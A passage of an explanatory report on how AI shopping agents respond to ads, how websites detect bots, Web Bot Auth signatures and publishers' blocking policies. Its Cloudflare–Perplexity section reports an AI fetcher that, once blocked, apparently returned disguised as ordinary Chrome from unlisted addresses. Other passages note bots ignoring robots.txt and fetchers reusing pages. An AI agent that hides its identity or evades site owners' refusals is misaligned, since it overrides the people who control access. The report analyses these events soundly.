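| Overall Pick tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Move from bottom row to top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Same move, with a sponsored tag | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

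The sponsored tag hurt a product's chances of being chosen about as much as a 10% price rise, or slightly more. This supports the claim that agents see advertisements and discount them. But the effect is small, and sellers are paying for the better position that comes with the tag. The last row of the table shows that a seller who bought a place in the top row would still have roughly doubled its chances with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but would have gained almost nothing with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

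A sponsored label can reduce a product's chance of being chosen much more when the agent receives data instead of a page, as it does through a connector. Allouah and colleagues repeated the test with a plain list in which each product had a field reading "sponsored: true" or "sponsored: false". The sponsored tag lowered a product's chance from 10% to 5.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 1.8% with GPT-4.1, but had no clear effect with Gemini. With GPT-4.1, the tag lowered a product's chance by more than the best position raised it. An untagged product with a 10% chance in eighth place would have had a 5% chance in first place with the tag. If a marketplace gave such an agent an honestly labelled list, its advertisers would be paying for a placement that made their products less likely to be chosen.

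These numbers go out of date quickly. In a simpler test, the products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to pick the better-rated product 71.7% of the time, GPT-4.1 failed 15.1% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, the model went from avoiding the top row to favouring it. That would have suddenly changed the value of a top-row position a seller had paid for, even though the shop had stayed the same.

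### Position, wording and endorsements

The large effect of position found in 2025 suggested that marketplaces could keep selling placement in their listings, but newer evidence makes this less certain. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with field data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more products than people did. They were still less likely to inspect lower-ranked products, but the drop was smaller than for people, and products in the middle of the list fared worst. Position affected the final choice mainly when the model did little reasoning before it answered.

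This may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models because they were slow, so they may have tested the agents that position affects most. Telling their agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. If agents reason more as they improve, a paid place near the top will probably be worth less to a seller than it is with human shoppers. That would hurt a marketplace even if agents ignored the word "Sponsored".

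Wording can influence an agent as well. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured its effect in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added one sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price. The sentence's "price-equivalent" is the smallest increase at which the model chose that product in at most half of the trials. The researchers varied which product came first and which one carried the sentence, so that neither could distort the result.

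In 113,472 trials with seven models, six of the test conditions looked equally strong when prices were equal, because the model chose the favoured product at least 95% of the time in each. But their effects were equivalent to price differences ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones. Some of the sentences carry real information, since a model might reasonably prefer a product with 100,000 buyers. However, one of the largest premiums was for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which states the same fact. Most of the models, including GPT-4o, the main one tested, were old by the time the paper appeared in October 2026.

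Sellers can influence shopping agents without buying an advertisement. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. In three quarters of cases, the rewrite made no significant difference to how often the agent chose the product. In the rest, the gains were often large, such as 21.8 percentage points for a mousepad when the agent used GPT-4.1. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the model. Sellers who can get an agent to choose their product by editing its description have less reason to pay a marketplace for a sponsored listing.

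The marketplace can still strongly influence agents' choices with its own "Overall Pick" tag, which more than doubled or even quadrupled a product's chances of being chosen in the 2025 tests. It could try to sell the tag, but a paid endorsement is an advertisement, and honestly labelling it as one might remove much of the effect.

### What a simulated shop cannot show

No advertiser paid for anything in these shops. With the text banner, GPT-4o clicked advertisements 71 times in 100 runs. At an illustrative $1 per click, the site would earn $71 if the advertising network counted the clicks as human, and nothing if it identified them as automated. After the Atlas browser launched, Search Engine Land reported a warning from the software company Search Atlas that the browser's clicks on paid advertisements look like a real visitor's and can cost advertisers just as much. As in Hasan's model,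 advertisers who expect such clicks will pay less.

The size of any loss also depends on how people would have behaved on the same page. If human shoppers avoid sponsored products about as much as agents do, the marketplace loses little when agents replace them. Allouah and colleagues chose not to include a human comparison, and Stöckl and Nitu had no human group. Wadi and Ma compared how agents and people responded to position, but not to the sponsored label.

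The mock shops were also much simpler than real ones. In the shop that Allouah and colleagues built, the agent saw a single page of eight products. It couldn't scroll, read reviews or go back to compare, and it knew nothing about its user. Real requests usually contain more detail, which can change the result. When the researchers told the agents to put price first, the Overall Pick tag had much less effect. Every experiment also measured an immediate click or choice, but much display advertising aims to make people remember a brand weeks later, which it can't do if only the agent sees the page.

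Experiments can be brought somewhat closer to real sites. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 agents in more than 80,000 experiments, varying prices, ratings and short persuasive messages, and compared the agents with humans. According to the MIT Media Lab, the study's software changes a page on its way to the agent, so it can turn any existing website into a test. Buecheler and colleagues describe the resulting shifts in choice as large and predictable. The method measures only what the agent does, not the site's advertising income.

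Real advertisements may also differ from the ones in the experiments. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched for advertising among servers that agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Only 0.57% of 101,363 open servers showed any evidence of it. Of the 6,499 advertisements they collected, 9.3% were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and many were affiliate links that earned the server's operator a commission. Because most of the advertisements had no such label, the penalties for sponsored labels measured in mock shops may rarely apply in this channel. The study recorded what servers sent to agents but did not test whether agents acted on it.

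A marketplace could settle much of this with its own data. It would first have to identify which visits came from agents. It could then show sponsored listings in a random half of those visits, hide them in the other half, and compare what it earned from each.

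## How websites detect bots, and the 2025 dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

Distinguishing AI agents from people is hard even for companies that specialise in it. In August 2025, Cloudflare and Perplexity publicly disagreed about who was sending several million requests a day to websites that Cloudflare protects.

The dispute began with complaints from Cloudflare's customers. They had used robots.txt to tell Perplexity's two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, to stay away, and had also set their firewalls to block both. Perplexity could still describe their pages. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, explain how Cloudflare tested the complaint:

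1. They bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that outsiders had no obvious way to discover.
2. They added a robots.txt file that barred all bots, and firewall rules that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers.
3. They asked Perplexity questions about the domains and watched which requests arrived.

Perplexity answered with details from the forbidden pages. When the firewall blocked Perplexity's declared bot, a program presented as Chrome on a Mac tried to fetch the content, using network addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare reported the same activity on tens of thousands of domains. It counted 3 to 6 million of these requests a day, in addition to 20 to 25 million from the declared bot. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the undeclared program.

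Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's fetcher read robots.txt, found that it was barred, and stopped. It also stopped when robots.txt allowed the visit but the site returned a block page.

### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity disputed both the count and the principle in *Agents or Bots?* (2025). It said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase, which is at most 1.5% of the traffic in question. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch" and said its screenshots showed that no content had been accessed, according to Dataconomy's *Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of evading anti bot rules* (2025).

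Perplexity argued that fetching a page for a user is not crawling, because a person has asked for the information. The company says it does not store the page or train on it.

The test on the new domains is good evidence about Perplexity's conduct. Hardly anyone else had a reason to visit those pages, so an accurate description of them almost certainly came from a fetch made for Perplexity. It makes little difference whether the request passed through Browserbase, which Perplexity admits using for some tasks. In its written reply, Perplexity does not explain how its answers got the content. However, Corral and colleagues don't say how many domains or questions they used, so it's unclear from the test how often this happened.

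The daily count is weaker evidence because the requests carried an ordinary Chrome label, and Cloudflare attributed them to Perplexity using machine learning and network signals that it did not publish in detail. If other Browserbase customers produce similar traffic, an outsider cannot tell which company is right. Both companies also had money at stake, since Perplexity needs access to pages, while Cloudflare sells bot blocking and a month earlier had begun testing a service that charges crawlers.

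No experiment could settle whether robots.txt should apply to requests a bot makes for a user. Kozak (2024), in *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My*, had already suggested clarifying what counts as a "crawler" in the robots.txt standard. But even if robots.txt doesn't apply to these requests, that doesn't justify getting around a firewall. A site owner who blocks Perplexity-User by name has refused that bot, and can't enforce the refusal if the bot can return identifying itself as Chrome.

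Fast Company Middle East summarises Perplexity's position as a rule that a site should give a person's bot whatever it would give the person. The rule ignores lost advertising income, but Cloudflare objected instead to bots that hide their identity and ignore site owners' wishes. Cloudflare did not say why its customers wanted Perplexity blocked.

### Which bots obey robots.txt

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) offers evidence from outside both companies. The *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) researchers changed a robots.txt file and scored how well each bot complied, from 0 to 1:

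| Bot | Did its operator promise to obey? | Waiting between requests | Limits on which pages to visit | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
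| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

A company's promise to obey robots.txt didn't reliably predict whether its bot would do so. Applebot scored almost as badly as Bytespider when the file banned it. PerplexityBot's low score is also relevant to the dispute because it is Perplexity's search crawler, so the argument that a user asked for the page doesn't apply.

Cloudflare's finding that ChatGPT behaved well is now out of date. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues asked AI services about pages on two websites they ran and logged every request for *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026). Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt in the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers never saw OpenAI's fetcher request the file, and they couldn't link any request for it to xAI's fetcher. Their sites allowed every bot, so the study couldn't test whether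 fetchers obey a ban, but a fetcher that doesn't read robots.txt can't follow it.

The change is consistent with OpenAI's decision in December 2025 to stop promising that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt. The two tests differ because Cloudflare tested ChatGPT itself, while the 2026 result comes from OpenAI's service for software developers.

Chen, Canini and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the pages they fetch and use them to answer other people's questions. That weakens the comparison between a fetch and a person's visit. If ten people ask about the same article, the publisher may see only one request and, if it charges for each fetch, be paid only once.

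### What each kind of detection measures

A site that cannot rely on robots.txt has to detect bots itself. Detection systems typically combine several signals into a score, and the site's owner sets the threshold above which the system blocks a visitor.

The simplest signal is the user-agent string, a label that a visitor's software sends to identify itself. It catches only bots that identify themselves as bots. Many browser agents run on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, and send the same string as an ordinary Chrome browser. An allowlist based on these strings also blocks bots that identify themselves accurately but are unknown to the site's owner, and sometimes people with unusual browsers.

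Public records link a request's network address to the company that runs the network, so a site can treat traffic from a data centre as more likely to come from bots than traffic from a household connection. This also flags people who use a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another company's computers. Judging requests by address can penalise everyone who shares an address with an abuser, as customers of a mobile network often do. Addresses also change hands, and Rijo (2026) warns in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that an allowlist of them goes out of date within a week.

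A website can take a connection fingerprint while it and the browser set up encryption. The browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists, so the site can check whether a visitor that identifies itself as Chrome sends the list Chrome normally sends. The site can take a browser fingerprint later, when code on the page reads details such as the screen size, time zone and installed plugins. People can look suspicious if they use an old device or a browser that hides these details for privacy.

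Wang and colleagues used 418 features of this kind in a classifier that detected all seven browser agents in their test. They found that these features did little to distinguish agents that shared the same browser. Another 50 features, which described typing, scrolling and mouse movement, worked much better. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) extends the method to identifying which agent is visiting, by adding the timing of requests and details of the connection.

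However, blocking visitors based on their behaviour risks blocking real people. Someone who uses a screen reader or voice control may never move a mouse, and a password manager fills in a form all at once. The classifier was tested on a fifth of the data, including about 109 human runs. Even if it had misjudged none of them, its true error rate on human runs could be almost 3%. The human volunteers were all students at one university, and the rate could be higher for people unlike them.

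Websites also need time to observe a visitor's behaviour. An online shop can watch a visitor browse before deciding whether to allow a purchase, but a news site has usually delivered the article by the time the visitor scrolls.

Some websites require visitors to pass a challenge before continuing. A CAPTCHA, for example, is a task meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. AI models can now do many of these tasks, while people with impaired sight or hearing can still fail them. Challenges do still stop some programs, as the undeclared traffic that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity failed Cloudflare's challenges.

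In proof of work, the site sends the visitor's computer a mathematical puzzle that takes some computing to solve but almost none to check. If each page requires one second of work, a person barely notices, but a crawler collecting a million pages needs nearly 12 days of processor time. An agent that opens 20 product pages for one shopper needs only 20 seconds. Proof of work therefore puts a heavy computing load on bulk collection without keeping out a shopping agent, and it is slowest for people with old phones.

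Device attestation relies on the maker of a phone or computer. The device sends a cryptographic statement that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its software. People who use old devices or install their own operating systems may be unable to provide one. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) reports that Cloudflare and browser makers are developing a related way to verify legitimate visits by people and AI agents.

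### Agents on the user's own computer

Most of these signals describe the device or the connection, which is why they work badly on an agent that runs in its user's own browser:

| Signal | Fetcher that names itself | Agent in a remote browser | Agent in the user's browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The bot's name | Often an ordinary browser | An ordinary browser |
| Network address | Usually a data centre | Usually a data centre | The user's home or office |
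| Browser fingerprint | Often no full browser | A browser on a cloud computer | The user's browser |
| Behaviour | No typing or scrolling | The agent's | The agent's and the user's, mixed |
| Attestation | Usually none | At most, the cloud computer's | The user's device |

Perplexity's Comet browser, for example, seems to request pages from the user's own desktop, according to *State of the AI Bots*, a report by TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI firms. The website therefore receives requests that come from a home IP address and are labeled as Chrome. Comet does not have to fake this, because it is a browser on the customer's computer, and the customer may have used it to visit the same shop by hand. Amazon has complained that agents like this do not identify themselves.

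Attestation would not help a site detect an agent running in a user's own browser, because the device is genuine. The site would have to rely on behaviour, which changes partway through a visit if the user types a search and then lets the agent take over. If the site blocks the agent, it also blocks the customer's browser, possibly in the middle of a purchase.

### What it costs to block people by mistake

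Suppose a site receives 10,000 visits, 200 of them by AI agents. Its detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people:

| Visitors | Total | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| People | 9,800 | 98 | 9,702 |

The detector correctly identifies 99% of people, yet 98 of the 278 visitors it blocks (35%) are human. That share depends heavily on how common agents are. If only 20 of the 10,000 visits came from agents, the same detector would block 18 agents and about 100 people.

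At 6 cents a visit, the news site in the earlier example loses $5.88 in advertising revenue by blocking those 98 people. Blocking the 180 agents earns nothing unless their users visit the site themselves. If half of them do, the site recovers $5.40 and is still 48 cents worse off. To break even, it needs 98 of the 180 users, or 54%, to visit. This calculation excludes the cost of serving agents and any higher price that advertisers might pay for a verified human audience. Even so, a site that blocks agents to protect its advertising can lose money if its detector makes a fairly ordinary number of mistakes.

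Showing suspicious visitors a challenge costs a site less than blocking them. If nine in ten of the wrongly flagged people pass it and carry on, the site loses about 10 human visits, worth 60 cents, but agents that can pass the challenge also get in.

Detection mistakes affect some people more than others. A person who uses a VPN or a screen reader is likely to trigger the same detector every time, and because companies such as Cloudflare protect many sites, that person may face the same obstacle across much of the web. A detector with an average error rate of 1% can therefore stop some people far more often than that.

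### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth lets honest bots prove which service sent them, instead of leaving websites to guess which visitors are bots. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version. Thibault Meunier works for Cloudflare and Sandor Major for Google.

The method uses a pair of linked keys, which are very large numbers. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. Suppose an agent wants a page from a shoe shop:

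1. The agent's operator creates the two keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one on its own website.
2. The agent writes its request and adds the web address where the shop can find the public key.
3. The agent signs that address together with the shop's domain name, the current time and an expiry time, and attaches the signature to the request.
4. The shop, or the firewall in front of it, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later requests.
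5. The shop checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed details or used a different private key.

An impostor who copies the agent's user-agent string still can't sign requests as that agent without the private key. The shop can then allow, limit or block the operator's signed requests wherever they come from.

This protection is weaker if an agent signs only the shop's domain and not the particular page, because anyone who obtained the signed request could then reuse it elsewhere on the site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its website and wait for other sites to update their copies.

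Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, gave the work to a group that adopted it on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft, although companies already use it:

- OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests.
- Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers developers a browser for agents that can sign requests, so that they meet fewer CAPTCHAs. Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN Security can check the signatures, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025).
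- Google signs some of Google-Agent's requests. In Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, the company advises sites to keep checking addresses and user-agent strings as well.
- Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build systems for agents' payments on the same foundation.

Signing works well for agents that run on a company's own servers. It is harder for agents that run on customers' laptops, because a private key copied to millions of laptops would soon leak.

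### Proving identity does not give permission

A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's private key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the site has authorised the visit. Anyone with a domain can publish a key and sign requests correctly. Reyzelman (2026) similarly writes in *Intent, Not Identity* that the check identifies a visitor without establishing whether the site should admit it.

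Websites can treat the same signature differently. AWS (2025) announced that its firewall would automatically let verified agents through. Seven months later, AWS (2026) began letting site owners charge agents and set different rules for verified and unverified ones. A verified agent might therefore read an article for free on one site and have to pay for a similar one on another.

Agent makers have mixed incentives to sign, because signing can spare an agent from CAPTCHAs but also makes it easy to block or charge. Browserbase, the cloud browser company that Perplexity named in its reply, compares a signed identity to a passport, which is only useful where someone accepts it. Browserbase says its role is to arrange that acceptance with the companies that run bot detection.

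Cloudflare has considerable influence over which agents get accepted. It keeps a list of "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* introduced this category in August 2025 for agents that end users direct. Agent Community objects that operators must apply to Cloudflare, meet its policies and send enough traffic to qualify. A small company's agent could sign every request properly and still be left off the list. Agent Community concedes that the checks also serve as quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers.

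Signatures would not have settled the dispute over Perplexity's traffic either. Cloudflare could have confirmed that any requests Perplexity signed were Perplexity's, but the 3 to 6 million disputed requests were unsigned. Meunier and Major caution that a site learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request. It may come from a person, an honest bot whose operator hasn't adopted signatures, or a bot hiding its identity.

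A signature also identifies the agent's operator, not the person using it. If one user of a popular agent places fraudulent orders, a shop that blocks the operator's signature also blocks all the agent's other users. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare now offers a partial remedy called a Hashed User ID, a coded label that lets a site act against one account without blocking everyone else. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition to take the wider problem to standards bodies, though it has not named the members.

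Rijo was reporting on Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), which mainly concerns agents that run on remote computers. Cloudflare argues that sites will have to stop blocking such intermediaries once most traffic comes from agents. It gives no figure for agents' current share of traffic and does not say when they might become the majority. For now, Cloudflare's customers also have the option of blocking some agents only on pages with advertisements.

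## Cloudflare's block on pages with advertisements, and news publishers that block by default

On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare announced that from 15 September, websites newly joining its network would by default block AI agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements, but admit search crawlers. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare, and owners who never open the settings keep its default. In August, Cloudflare replaced the plan with a milder one. The July version still matters because Cloudflare openly gave human attention as its reason for blocking agents.

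### Three kinds of AI traffic

Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, sort AI traffic by what a bot does on a site:

- Search bots build an index of the site so that a search engine or AI system can answer questions from it later. The owner can expect visitors or some other return.
- Agents act for a person, usually in real time. This category includes fetchers such as ChatGPT-User and browser agents such as Claude or Gemini operating Chrome.
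- Training bots collect material that becomes part of an AI model.

A website owner can allow all search bots, block them everywhere, or block them only on pages with advertisements. Agents have the same three settings, as training bots did in July.

Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement on a page shows that the owner wanted a person to visit the page and see the ad. Search bots tend to send people there, while agents and training bots may keep them away. Cloudflare had made a similar argument about training crawlers a year earlier, noting that creators who earn their living from advertising depend on views.

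The reasoning applies better to a news site than to a marketplace, which loses its commission if it blocks an agent that is about to place an order.

Cloudflare also has to identify which pages carry advertisements. Its *Block AI Bots* refers to "automated detection" without describing the method. A banner from an advertising server usually comes with recognisable code, but a sponsored listing may come from an online shop's own database, in the same format as every other product. A detector that looked for advertising code could miss that listing.

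Some crawlers serve several purposes. Googlebot, for example, collects pages for Google's search results, and Cloudflare also classifies it as a crawler for AI training. Under the July plan, Cloudflare would block or admit such a bot according to the strictest rule that applied to any of its purposes. Website owners could opt out in their security settings before 15 September.

### Signals about reuse

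Lee and Becker also announced a test of a new signal about what a bot may do with a page after reading it. It extends Cloudflare's Content Signals, which are short statements that a site owner adds to robots.txt. An owner who welcomes search, refuses training and allows limited reuse would publish this:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference
Allow: /
```

The new part, "use", has three values. "Immediate" allows a bot to interact with the page but not to store or reuse anything. "Reference" allows it to index the page, quote an excerpt and link back. "Full" allows it to summarise and reproduce the content. If the owner leaves a signal out, Cloudflare treats this as no preference.

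Like the rest of robots.txt, these signals only state a preference. Cloudflare withdraws "Verified" status from bots it finds abusing them, and its customers' sites then stop admitting those bots. But abuse is hard to detect, because Cloudflare can see a bot request a page but not what the AI company later does with it. For example, the reuse that Chen, Canini and colleagues found in the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would break an "immediate" rule.

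### What happened to Googlebot

Under the July plan's strictest-rule policy, a site that blocked training would also have blocked Googlebot and the search crawlers of Apple and Microsoft, even if its owner had only switched on Cloudflare's older "Block AI bots" button. A new site that kept the default would have hidden its advertising-funded pages from Google, although the default officially allowed search. Google supplies about 88% of the visits that websites receive through referrals, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare's report on the market for web content.

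In early August, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) described an anecdotal claim that this was already happening. The claim is weak evidence, but it shows why site owners might have been nervous.

Lee, in *Say it once*, announced a different policy on 21 August. Owners could now set training to "Disallow", which writes a no-training preference into robots.txt. A crawler that combines search and training can still enter a site with this setting if its operator meets four conditions:

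1. The crawler respects a no-training preference in robots.txt.
2. Site owners can opt out of AI summaries.
3. Site owners can see which of their pages the operator made available for training, along with figures on how their content performed in search.
4. The operator can show publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's ordinary search results.

Lee also changed the default. New customers can tick a box to report that they earn money from pages with advertisements, which sets training to "Disallow". Other new customers start with no blocks. The option to block bots only on pages with advertisements still exists.

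| Visitor | July plan, on pages with advertisements | August default for a new site that reports advertising income |
|---|---|---|
| Search crawler | Allow | Allow |
| AI agent | Block | No block announced |
| Training crawler | Block | Disallow |
| Crawler for both search and training | Block | Allow for search, if its operator meets the conditions |

Cloudflare appears to have dropped the default block on agents before it began. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* still listed the block as starting on 15 September, but Lee mentions no default restriction on agents. Cloudflare's *Changelog* announces the July plan but does not later record that it took effect.

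Googlebot kept its access when the date arrived. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" label for crawlers and a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reported that Google and Apple honoured sites' refusals to allow training, while Microsoft's Bing did not yet support such refusals through robots.txt. Cloudflare therefore seems to have announced the arrangement before Microsoft had met even the first of the August conditions. In August, PPC Land had also found no major operator offering the page-by-page record of training that the third condition requires.

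The search companies' position was strong because few websites can do without Google. Regulators have more power over Google than a single site does. On 3 June, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority required Google to give publishers a way to refuse its AI search features, and the main obligations took legal force on 3 December. For now, the control Google offers publishers applies to a whole domain. According to PPC Land, page-level control is due in March 2027.

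Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (November 2026) announced tools for seeing and controlling personal agents. Site owners can now allow or block the most popular agents individually, so a shop could admit one company's agent and refuse another's. The controls apply only to agents that Cloudflare can recognise. In a related tool that shows which AI assistants log in to customers' accounts, unrecognised assistants appear as ordinary traffic.

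### How much traffic comes from agents

Weiss and colleagues write that "agent traffic" has crossed a historic threshold, because more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. But that figure counts all non-human traffic, including training crawlers, search crawlers, price scrapers, uptime monitors and attackers, most of which act for no particular person. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling bots, so it benefits when bots look like a large problem.

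PPC Land reports that bots accounted for 57.4% of traffic to HTML content on Cloudflare's network in early June 2026. HTML is the main file of a web page. A person's browser also loads images, scripts and other files that many bots skip, so the bots' share would probably be smaller if Cloudflare counted every file. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* gives a nearly identical figure, 57.5%, but describes it as a share of all web requests.

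Cloudflare gives no figure for agents alone. The best available estimate comes from its breakdown of crawlers by purpose. Training accounted for 51.8% of crawler requests, crawlers with mixed purposes for 36.6%, and search for 8.6%, according to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*. The remainder is an upper limit for traffic that Cloudflare would classify purely as agents:

100% − 51.8% − 36.6% − 8.6% = 3.0% of crawler requests

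If the same proportions held for all automated traffic, agents would account for less than 2% of page requests:

3.0% × 57.5% ≈ 1.7%

People make the other 42.5% of page requests, so this would be about one agent request for every 25 requests by people. This rough estimate would be too high if the remaining 3% includes other kinds of bot, or if bots outside the breakdown include few agents. It would be too low if the mixed category contains many agents, and it leaves out any browser agent that Cloudflare mistakes for a person. It also combines fetchers that read one page with agents that shop, so the share of requests from agents that could place an order is smaller still.

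The news site from the earlier example gets 3,000 page views from 1,000 human visits and earns $60. At one agent request for every 25 human ones, it would receive about 120 agent requests. If each request replaced one human page view, the site would lose $2.40. If each replaced a whole three-page visit, it would lose $7.20. A business with thin margins would notice these losses, but they are far smaller than the phrase "more than half of traffic" would lead a reader to expect.

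Training crawlers are growing much faster than that estimate for agents might suggest. Their share of crawler requests rose from 22% in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026, according to Weiss and colleagues. They also send few visitors to the sites they crawl. PPC Land reports Cloudflare figures ranging from 118 crawls per referred visitor for the best operator to nearly 50,000 for the worst. A publisher worried about bots in 2026 therefore had more reason to look at training crawlers than at agents.

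### Publishers that block by default

Some large publishers have gone further than Cloudflare's defaults by switching to allowlists, which block every bot except those named, unlike a conventional blocklist, which blocks only the bots it names. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reports that The Atlantic switched in late 2025, the magazine publisher People Inc. in early 2026, and Reuters and Time in May 2026.

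People Inc. had been blocking about 2,100 user agents. After the switch it blocked more than 30,000, according to Lindsay Van Kirk, who leads innovation there. The increase shows how many bots a publisher can leave off its list, but it is a poor measure of traffic because many of the 30,000 may rarely visit. The count also excludes any browser agent that identifies itself as ordinary Chrome.

Blocking bots by default can disrupt a publisher's own operations. Van Kirk said People Inc. broke all its email syndication for about five minutes because it had forgotten that its partners' software checks links before publishing. Time avoids such problems with a list of about 70 approved bots, including the systems that keep its own website running. Time also sells advertising in text-only pages made for AI systems, so its policy is closer to making money from AI access than to preventing it.

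Reuters admits bots that offer at least one of four things: a paid licence, visitors, help running the site, or help earning money from it. The last category includes advertising companies' bots, so a publisher that blocked every bot could interfere with its own advertising.

Reuters also allows ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's fetcher, although it doesn't view advertisements. This is some evidence against the theory that publishers block bots to protect advertising. But ChatGPT may link to the article, and Phil Andraos of Reuters told Digiday that visitors sent by bots help both subscriptions and advertising. Reuters appears to judge a bot by its effect on the whole business.

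Its executives mostly spoke about bargaining power. Reuters relies on robots.txt for its default block, but TollBit found that 30% of AI bots' scrapes in late 2025 ignored such rules. Alphonse Hardel, who runs licensing at Reuters, accepts that the file isn't binding and wants it to start a conversation about payment. Stronger blocks can also make scraping slower and more expensive. Van Kirk said that blocking adds two seconds to most scrapers' requests and forces some to pay for networks of home internet addresses.

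Reuters also has a more immediate benefit, because serving fewer bots saves it almost enough money to pay for the bot-blocking service, according to Hardel. This saving doesn't depend on whether anyone sees an advertisement, so a shop with no advertising could have the same reason to block crawlers.

The kinds of sites that block AI bots provide better evidence for the advertising explanation. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) found that about 75% of 30 leading news publishers had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Fewer than 60% of the 500 largest news sites blocked AI bots, compared with fewer than 10% of leading retailers. We would expect this pattern if businesses that depend on attention resist hardest. But news publishers also sell the text that AI companies copy, while retailers usually want everyone to read their product descriptions,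 so the comparison cannot show whether publishers block bots to protect advertising or to keep control of their content.

*Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* mentions that some publishers have left Google Search altogether, partly because they don't want Google's agents to bypass their display advertisements. By leaving, they gave up a major source of readers.

### What a publisher gains and loses by blocking

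The argument for blocking is that AI answers replace visits to publishers' sites. Zhao and Berman cite a 2025 finding by the Pew Research Center that Google users click links less often when an AI summary appears in the results. The summaries may not be the cause, because the searches that produce them may differ from those that don't. Someone looking for a simple fact, for example, might not have clicked anyway. The finding is also about Google's search page, which blocking OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawlers doesn't affect.

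Zhao and Berman's traffic data are consistent with this account. Search visits to leading news sites were broadly stable until Google introduced its AI summaries in May 2024, and then they fell. Google also changed its ranking system that August, so the summaries may not explain the whole fall.

They mainly asked whether blocking helps, and used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at publishers that blocked AI crawlers with the change over the same weeks at publishers that hadn't. Suppose visits to a publisher fall from 100 million to 95 million after it blocks, while visits to the others rise from 100 million to 102 million. The estimated effect is a loss of 7 million visits, because the publisher would presumably have gained 2 million without the block.

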